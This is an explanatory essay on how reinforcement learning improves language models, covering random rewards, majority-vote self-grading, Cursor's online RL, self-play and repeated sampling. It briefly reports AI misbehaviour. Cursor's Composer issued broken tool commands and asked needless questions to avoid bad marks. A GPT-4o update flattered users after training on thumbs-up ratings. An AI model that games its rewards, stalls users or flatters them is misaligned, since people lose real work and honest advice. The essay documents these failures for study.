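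Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and assigned rewards by coin toss. An early version of OLMo 2 improved from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent on held-out problems. Removing the instruction gave a very different result. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which weakens the view that only Qwen's mathematics models respond to random rewards. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, the ability must have been in the model already.

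A higher benchmark score after reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker, and a comparison with random rewards is more useful. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random ones did, and on a test that Qwen could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. We can't use these results to estimate how much of R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME came from correct rewards, because the effect of random rewards varies so much between models and tests.

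### Longer training and rare solutions

The main evidence for new abilities in 2025 came from ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training took 16,000 GPU-hours, and the model found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. ProRL's supporters can argue that the runs Yue and colleagues examined were too short or too narrow for such strategies to appear.

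Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured coverage with up to 1,024 attempts. On mathematics tests, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 usually fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

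They also used a language model to help sort solutions by their main idea, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

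Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach was new, because an approach that the base model uses 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not appearing in any of them. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that these approaches were absent from the base model. In their mathematical account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning trains both steps, but changing how often the model chooses each existing strategy can by itself widen or narrow coverage. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it within the same number of attempts.

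The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one therefore depends on how many attempts we allow, and for long tasks it has little practical meaning. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many in the test suite of METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Reliability alone could produce a change nearly as large. In the earlier example of a fifty-step task, a model that got each step right 98 percent of the time finished 36 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it would finish about once in 70,000 attempts and would probably fail all of 1,024. Training could raise the model from 80 to 98 percent per step without teaching it any step it couldn't already do.

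## Models graded by themselves or by their users

Most of what people ask language models to write has no checker, and even in mathematics the problems that matter most have no known answers. To use reinforcement learning on such tasks, researchers and companies have tried getting scores from the model itself and from the people who use it.

### Judging better than writing

A model that marks its own work can still learn from the marks if it judges better than it writes. Few people can find the factors of 8,633 in their heads, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm that they are right. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, called this difference the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, the model judges its own answers and keeps only those it accepts:

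gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, and then judges them itself. It accepts 50 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 65 it keeps, 77 percent are right, compared with 60 percent of the original 100, a gap of 17 percentage points. If it had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would have been zero however many answers it wrote.

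A model that trains on the 65 answers and imitates them perfectly will be right 77 percent of the time. Self-training removes only the mistakes the model can recognise. It judged the 15 wrong answers among the 65 to be right, and it will probably accept them again in the next round. If its verdicts never changed, it would now accept everything it wrote, and the gap would be zero.

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from base models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. With nearly every judging method, small models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, gained nothing on mathematics problems. For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, three methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65. When the judging method was reliable, models pretrained with more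 compute could remove a larger share of their errors. The researchers suspect that this share rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about the same amount.

The gap also depends on the task. On 3,610 trivia questions it was below 1 point for every Qwen2 model, even though the largest answered 41 percent of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact has no way to check an answer that depends on it. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved only 8.8 percent, but about 26 percent of the solutions it kept were correct. Smaller models gained nothing, although checking a finished grid is easy in principle.

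When the researchers repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Pass@1 rose, but pass@k with a large k fell, perhaps because the model rejected correct answers that it rarely produced. Part of the first round's gain came from two of the models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from judgement.

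*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews other methods with the same limit. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the improvement stops after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models that revise their reasoning often make it worse. Song and colleagues found that using a more capable model as the judge widens the gap again, but the first model then learns partly from the second, as in distillation.

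### The majority vote as an answer key

A simpler way to grade without an answer key is to ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this grade as the reward for reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. Their model answered each question 64 times, and an attempt scored 1 if it agreed with the most common answer and 0 if it didn't. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trained on the test questions themselves, without seeing the answers.

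Whether the vote helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. The table shows three possible sets of eight attempts to compute 17 × 24, which is 408.

| Answers | Winner of the vote | Attempts that get the right score |
|---|---|---|
| 408 three times, 398 twice, three others once each | 408 | 8 of 8 |
| 408 three times, 398 four times, one other once | 398 | 1 of 8 |
| 408 once, 398 twice, five others once each | 398 | 5 of 8 |

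In each of the first two rows, the model is right in three of eight attempts. In the first row its mistakes differ from one another, so the correct answer is the most common one and training pushes the model towards it. In the second row four attempts make the same mistake, and training makes that mistake more common.

The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, the competition DeepSeek used to track R1-Zero. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, close to what the researchers got by training on the same questions with the correct answers. On GPQA's science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

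These gains are surprising because the vote on AIME was usually wrong. At the start it picked the correct answer for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual attempts received the correct score. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer accounted for only 16.6 percent of attempts. When a wrong answer won the vote, most other wrong answers differed from it and so correctly scored 0, as in the third row. Zuo and colleagues call these cases lucky hits and consider them a main reason the method works.

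That 92 percent is less reassuring than it sounds. In the third row, five of the eight scores are right, but training makes only the wrong answer, 398, more likely. The correct answer becomes less likely, along with the other answers that lost the vote. A wrong vote does less damage when the model's mistakes are scattered, but the model still doesn't learn the answer to that question.

Some of the improvement probably came from something other than better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty, which would be strange if weak mathematics were holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. The untrained model may often have kept generating text until it reached the limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B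 also gained 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards.

The result for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is harder to explain away because DeepSeek had already trained this model to reason at length. Training with majority voting still raised its AIME score from 51.7 to 69.2 percent, or about five more of the 30 questions. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, by contrast, scored 0.8 percent before training and zero after.

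### What more votes can't correct

A larger vote makes the winner more certain, whether or not the winner is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error. A small sample can miss the answer that the model really favours, and the model can favour a wrong answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that m attempts miss its favourite is at most

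exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Suppose a model makes several independent attempts at a question and is rewarded for matching the majority answer. If each attempt is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. When each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time with 15 attempts and about 95 percent with 65. When each has a 40 percent chance, the same increase cuts the majority's chance of being right from 21 percent to 5, so writing more text makes a model that is usually wrong more likely to reward its own mistake.

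Wang and colleagues add that nobody can generally detect a wrong majority without outside information, because it can be as large as a right one. Their proposed training method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by making smaller changes when the vote is close. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training rewards a popular wrong answer, whose share of the vote then grows each round. It proposes verifying answers with a tool, which provides outside information.

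### Early gains, then collapse

Zuo and several other members of the team behind test-time reinforcement learning later asked how far it could go. The study, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, starts with what a single round does. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best the model can do for its reward is to raise it to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

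where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its previous version. The odds of the majority answer are multiplied by the same factor every time. If the factor is 2, an answer that starts at 40 percent goes to 57, 73, 84 and then 91 percent. A real training step covers only part of this distance, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, the model ends up giving it every time. Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

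The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding one copy for matching its own most common answer and another for matching the correct answer. On three competition tests, the first copy initially did as well as the second, and sometimes better. Its answers then became more consistent while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied the temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts, but accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

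Other ways of rewarding confidence also failed. A model rewarded for the total probability of its answer learned to write very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Models rewarded for low uncertainty per token padded their answers with repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its initial answer. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

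Over 600 steps, models trained on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise its verdicts on a few dozen problems without changing its general behaviour. This would explain why the original method worked on tests with 30 or 40 questions, and it suggests that the method may be hard to scale up.

The oddest result came from training on 32 problems that the researchers picked because the majority vote was wrong. After the first hundred steps, the vote never matched the true answer, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024 and on another competition, AMC 2023. It can't have learned this from correct grades. As with random rewards, the most likely explanation is that training strengthened habits that already worked on other problems. Such transfer may also explain how Zuo and colleagues trained a model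 that finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. The formula treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for how training on one question can change which answer wins on another.

He and colleagues did find a task on which a model could grade itself without collapsing. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so finding a solution requires search but checking one requires only arithmetic. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own solutions, improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. Song and colleagues' gap is at its widest here, but a developer hardly needs the model's judgement for this task, because a few lines of code can check the answer.

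### A collapse with a real checker

Training can also fail when the grades are correct. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems and rewarded programs that passed when a grader ran them. The model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin attributes this to the model first sharpening useful skills and then relying on a few patterns that had earned rewards. Penalizing the model for moving away from an earlier version did not prevent the fall.

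That curve comes from a single run, and the readings seem very noisy, judging by other numbers in the study. One 50-step run ended at 6 percent, but the next run started from its saved parameters and opened at 63 percent. Another run began at 63 percent and finished at 81, but averaged only 27 in between. The highest of many noisy readings will exceed the last one even if the model hasn't changed.

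Lin's larger experiment chained ten runs of 20 steps, with five repetitions. The final success rate averaged 11.8 percent with a basic form of reinforcement learning and 20.7 percent with the group-relative method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Under both methods, a typical run ended about 17 points below its peak, though noise could account for some of that. R1-Zero kept improving for thousands of steps, so training with a checker can end in collapse but usually does not.

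A falling score therefore does not by itself show that the grades were at fault when self-grading fails. The direct comparison between grading by vote and grading by answer key is stronger evidence, because both copies used the same model and the same problems, and their scores diverged only after the vote had stopped being a reliable guide to the correct answers.

### Cursor Tab: 400 million requests a day

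Users know things the model doesn't, such as what they were trying to do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has built its training around this knowledge. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to the code and shows a suggestion if it is confident enough. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day because it runs on every user action.

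The training signal is whether the user accepts or rejects the suggestion, so nobody has to write down what a good suggestion looks like. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent.

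Reinforcement learning works best on attempts by the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version are less useful for deciding what to change in the new one. Most developers release a new model every few months, but Cursor releases new versions of Tab throughout the day and trains on users' reactions. ZenML, which keeps a database of commercial AI systems, reports that each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle.

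According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions with an accept rate of 25 percent, users would have accepted 250 and rejected 750. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 253 and reject 537, or 28 percent fewer rejections.

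These are the company's own figures, and the training also rewarded a higher accept rate. A model can raise that rate by offering only short, obvious completions. The accept rate doesn't measure whether programmers finished their work sooner or wrote better code.

Of the systems described so far, Tab comes closest to a model that improves because people use it. Volume helps because users accept or reject each suggestion. The returns still diminish, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of suggestions. With a million displayed suggestions, an accept rate of 25 percent can be measured to within about 0.04 percentage points, and a hundred million narrow that to 0.004. The extra volume is more useful for situations that are rare in the smaller sample, such as an uncommon programming language.

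### Composer learns to avoid bad marks

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Its work is harder to score because a user may keep part of an edit, undo it an hour later or complain in the next message. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, Cursor turned billions of tokens of real interactions into rewards and released a new version every five hours. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor again took these measurements itself, and the gains are small apart from speed.

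Composer also learned to score well without doing the work. It issued broken commands to its tools, which avoided negative rewards. It also put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions, because users couldn't object to edits it hadn't made. Cursor could spot these habits in the records of programming sessions, but similar habits are harder to see in ordinary conversation.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

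On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other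 changes.

GPT-4o and Composer both went wrong by getting better at what their developers scored, which was slightly different from what people needed. The gap was smaller in programming, because code that doesn't work soon fails and the user deletes it. But someone who gets bad advice in a flattering tone may give it a thumbs-up that evening and discover the problem months later, too late for the rating to reflect it.

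OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small comparison seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. A trial that measures whether users like the answers has the same weakness as a reward based on their approval. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell.

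## Models that set their own problems

People supplied nearly all the tasks in the training described so far, which used checkers, votes and users' reactions. A model that wrote its own tasks would never run out of practice, and the volume of its writing would matter because more writing would mean more exercises. A theorem from information theory seems to rule this out.

### What processing can't add

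Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. Let W be the part of the world that people write about, X the text they have written, and Y anything a computer makes out of X, including whatever a model writes after training on it. The data processing inequality is then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

No way of rewriting, filtering or recombining the text can tell us more about the world than the text did.

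Suppose a lake is equally likely to be more or less than 100 metres deep, and the only document about it has a 90 percent chance of being right. The document carries 0.53 bits of information about the depth. A model trained on it repeats the document's answer 90 percent of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise, so a single statement from the model is right 82 percent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A reader with a million such statements can tell almost for certain what the document said, which recovers the full 0.53 bits. A billion statements give no more, because none of them shows whether the document was right.

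This is the strongest theoretical argument that models don't improve by writing. It assumes only that no other information about the world enters between X and Y. The limit doesn't apply to measurements, new documents and users' reactions, because they add such information.

An answer key in mathematics is harder to classify. The inequality comes from Shannon's theory, in which the answer to 17 × 24, 408, adds zero bits for anyone who has the question, because the question determines the answer. A program's output likewise adds zero bits for anyone who has the program and its input. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned a great deal from answers of this kind, so Shannon's bits must leave out something that matters in training.

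### AlphaZero and the rules of chess

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without seeing any human games. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and which player is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then shifts the network's move estimates towards the moves the search chose, and its predictions of the winner towards the actual results, so the next games start with a stronger network.

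According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero used a single design for chess, shogi and Go, and through self-play alone became stronger than the other leading programs in all three. Earlier chess and shogi programs had relied on methods built for one game. In Go, nobody had found rules of thumb that worked well, and DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had to learn from a database of games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero had to choose far better which positions to examine, and the judgement it used to do so was stored in its parameters.

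A chess network trained by self-play starts with only the rules, which fit on a few pages, and a short learning algorithm. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, under classical information theory, the trained network can therefore contain hardly any information beyond the rules and the algorithm. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any human.

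### Structure that a limited learner can use

They answer that the classical theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules, so it would learn nothing new from AlphaZero's network. For an observer with limited computing power, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of computing with them.

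To measure this difference, Finzi and colleagues ask how briefly one could describe a data set X using a program P that predicts it. The description has two parts, the program itself and the details it fails to predict, and the program must run within a time limit T. If P\* is the program that makes the total shortest, then

epiplexity = length of P\*

time-bounded entropy = average of log₂(1/P\*(X))

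Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with a given computing budget can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that learner.

A quick way to estimate epiplexity is to add up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss was above its final value. If the loss starts 3 bits above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million tokens, the sum is 1.5 million bits. If the same fall takes only 1,000 tokens, because the pattern is simple, the sum is 1,500 bits. If the loss never falls, the sum is zero. This method usually gives figures several times higher than a more rigorous one, but the two mostly rank data sets similarly.

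Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. A language model was given the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The three rules in the table are about equally short and take the same computation to run.

| Rule | Course of the training | Random to the model | Epiplexity |
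|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Little | Low |
| 30 | Loss did not fall | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| 54 | Loss kept falling slowly | Some | High |

Computation can therefore create structure for a model to learn, but it can also create noise or trivial patterns. Finzi and colleagues advise choosing processes that are hard to run backwards. For example, a computer can easily multiply 89 by 97, and a model can then be given the harder problem of factoring 8,633. They saw a related effect with a large collection of chess games. A model could derive the final board by simple bookkeeping when the moves came first, but had to infer the moves when the board came first. Models with enough compute learned more structure from the harder version, even though the games were the same.

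The data processing inequality still holds. Computing can turn the rules of chess into skill at chess, but it can't reveal the depth of the lake. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 and be no better at answering questions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure guarantees no improvement on any particular task.

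### Absolute Zero: one model as teacher and pupil

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a version of self-play for programming. A single language model writes problems and then tries to solve them, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. To make a problem, the model writes a short Python program and an input. Python runs the program, which supplies the output. The researchers reject programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice. The model then faces one of three tasks:

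- Deduction gives it the program and the input, and it has to predict the output.
- Abduction gives it the program and the output, and it has to find an input that produces that output. Factoring 8,633 would be a problem of this kind.
- Induction gives it a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and it has to write a program that also fits pairs it hasn't seen.

As a solver, the model earns a reward for correct answers. As a proposer, it earns a reward that depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that are right:

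reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer a reward of 0.75, and one it gets right in seven of eight earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial problems earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the average reward with eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The proposer therefore does best by writing problems that the solver gets right about 26 percent of the time.

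The loop started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice had been in code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

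The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle applies only to this last stage. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder had already learned from a vast amount of human code in pretraining, and some of the gain may come from training that made existing ability easier to use. The general Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8 after self-play, barely above the 46.7 of Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Qwen models also improve at mathematics when they train on random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker starting model, gained 3.2 points from self-play and 4.5 from training on problems people had chosen.

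Training the model to write better problems contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general Qwen model only to solve problems, its average score still reached 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7 in the full version. Showing the model earlier problems and asking it to write different ones mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8 without this step. Most of the benefit seems to have come from a varied supply of problems with reliable answers.

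### Three rounds of Lua programs

Self-play could improve a model repeatedly, because a better model should write better problems to train on. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and registered the criteria for success before the runs. The model wrote small programs in Lua, a simple programming language, and predicted each program's output four times. If any prediction was wrong, Schröder added the program and its output from the Lua interpreter to the training set. After each round, Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on everything collected so far, and the resulting model wrote the programs for the next round. The three rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, and four independent series completed all three.

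Unlike R1-Zero, the model trained on the interpreter's output, so it could learn even from programs whose output it never predicted correctly. In earlier experiments, the model learned only from rewards for its own attempts, and its score hardly changed.

On an exam of 889 programs that Schröder had chosen because the original model failed on them, that model got 12 right and the four final models got between 192 and 241. This met the registered criterion, but the way he chose the programs meant that the score had little room to fall. He then drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without regard to what the model could do, and trained other copies of the original model for a single round on programs it had written itself.

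| Programs in the training set | Collected over repeated rounds | Written by the original model, one round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

Accuracy on the fresh exam doubled, but the first round produced no measurable gain, so the result missed the registered criterion of improvement in every round. Repeated rounds scored 2.1 points higher than a single round, with an error range of −0.2 to 4.6, but they also used 57 percent more training steps. The study therefore doesn't show that an improved model produced better problems than the original.

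More programs helped, with diminishing returns. In the single-round runs, the first 900 programs added 4.1 points and the next 1,200 added 2.2, so the gain per program fell by more than half.

Throughout the study, the model had to answer without reasoning first. When Schröder let the untrained model reason before answering, it got at least 47.3 percent right, far more than the best result without reasoning. Training had improved the quick answers, but the model could already predict much of a program's output by working through it line by line. Taking the most common of four quick answers gave 8.1 percent, no better than a single answer, so a majority vote would have been a poor substitute for the interpreter.

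The loop had no demonstrable benefit on more practical work. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's verified work solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks from real software projects, compared with 20 before training, a difference that chance could easily explain. A 27-billion-parameter model trained for two rounds on its own experience as a programming agent did no better than before, but it had already solved about nine in ten of the test tasks, which left little room to improve. Schröder limits these conclusions to the set-ups he tried. Outsiders can't check the main result directly because the fresh exam is unpublished.

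### Pretraining without any human text

Both of these experiments began with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks whose parameters are random numbers. One network, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, in which every string of symbols runs as a program. The programs print sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255, which can encode text, images or sound). The other network, the learner, trains to predict each next byte, as in ordinary pretraining.

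The hard part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues gave a program a high reward if its output would change the learner's parameters a lot in the direction they had moved over the second half of training so far. Sequences the learner already predicts well barely change its parameters, and noise tends to push them in unrelated directions. If the reward instead depended on how hard a sequence is to predict, the generator could get it by printing random bytes, which are as useless to a learner as rule 30.

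Within 512 rounds, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these in 164 million randomly written programs. In another test, new models trained on programs from later in the run predicted text, sound and images better than models trained on earlier programs. The later programs also had higher epiplexity.

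Neither network ever trained on natural data, although the researchers did use some to choose training settings. The learner's loss on web text still fell with compute according to a power law:

L = E + A/C^0.123

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 25 percent of the loss above E. For ordinary training on text, Cowsik and colleagues cite exponents of 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to reductions of 10 to 20 percent, and they call their own exponent comparable or slightly higher. That comparison depends on the choice of studies, since the corrected Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.178, or a reduction of about a third.

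Similar exponents can also come with very different losses. Learners with a million parameters had a loss of 5.34 bits per byte on web text, equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely bytes. Guessing all 256 values with equal probability would give a loss of 8. At about 4.5 bytes per token, Chinchilla's predicted loss is roughly 0.6 bits per byte. Chinchilla is 70,000 times larger, which accounts for some of the difference. The corrected formula was fitted to models far larger than a million parameters, but if it held at that size, ordinary training on the same amount of data would give about 2 bits per byte, or four equally likely choices.

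More self-play could close only part of this gap. Cowsik and colleagues explain why by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u stands for general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that appear in many kinds of data. D_c stands for particular facts, such as the spelling of English words or the depth of a lake. Self-play can increase D_u as long as compute is available, but it doesn't change D_c, so the loss levels off well above E. The researchers say that facts about a particular world have to come from contact with that world, and they don't propose replacing natural data.

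Self-play could still be useful before ordinary training. A model of 24 million parameters that started from a self-play network needed 28 percent less natural data to finish learning from images and 35 percent less for sound. It also learned faster from text. However, its lead over a model trained from scratch had narrowed considerably by the end, and the comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play. For text, simple artificial grammars designed by people gave better results than self-play. All of these models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at commercial scale.

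### Why board games are easier

The gains from self-play in language models are modest compared with AlphaZero's, in large part because of the games AlphaZero played. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so they are enough to score every game correctly. Practice games also follow the same rules as tournament games, so everything AlphaZero learned against itself applied directly to other opponents. Absolute Zero's model practised on short Python functions to improve its performance on other programming tasks and on mathematics. It did improve to some extent, but the practice did not guarantee that its skills would transfer.

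A player facing itself also always has an opponent of exactly its own strength. Leaving draws aside, it wins about half its games however good it becomes, and reinforcement learning gets the most information from tasks with about that success rate. As the opponent improves, it can also learn to exploit weaknesses it previously missed. Language models that set their own problems need another way to keep the difficulty right. Zhao and colleagues had to reward problems of the right difficulty, and Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards at small scale before choosing theirs. In Schröder's study, the supply of useful problems shrank as the model improved. The share of its own programs that the model failed to predict perfectly fell from around 90 percent in the first round to around 50 percent in the third.

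Competition also keeps chess practice relevant, because two strong players trying to win will mostly reach positions that matter in strong play. Nothing similar guides the choice among possible programs. Most programs print nothing of interest, and a problem can be exactly as hard as the reward requires without teaching anything that people need.

Most uses of language have no checker that can judge an answer the way a game's rules decide who won, and some depend on facts that a model can't learn through practice. A model could become very good at arguing by taking both sides of a million invented tax cases, but it would still have to read this year's tax law to know what someone owes.

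## Many attempts at one problem

Without further training, a model can produce more text on a problem by attempting it many times or reasoning about it for longer. How much this helps depends on how hard the problem is for the model and whether there is a way to check its answers.

### From one attempt to 250

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

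The best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects that uses each project's own tests to check whether a code change works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43 percent with one attempt. Repeated attempts also helped much weaker models. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, solved 0.27 percent of a sample of MATH problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000.

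Repeated attempts did not always help. None of the Pythia models solved any of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had trained on little code.

Brown and colleagues also recorded that an attempt at a SWE-bench Lite problem with the DeepSeek model cost $0.0072. At that price, the cost of each additional solution rises steeply.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per additional solution |
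|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2 | $0.05 |
| 5 | 29.6% | $11 | $0.21 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $6.70 |

Five attempts were still good value in 2024. With the same software around the model, one attempt per problem solved 24 percent of the problems for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7 percent for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why the average improves slowly

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

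pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

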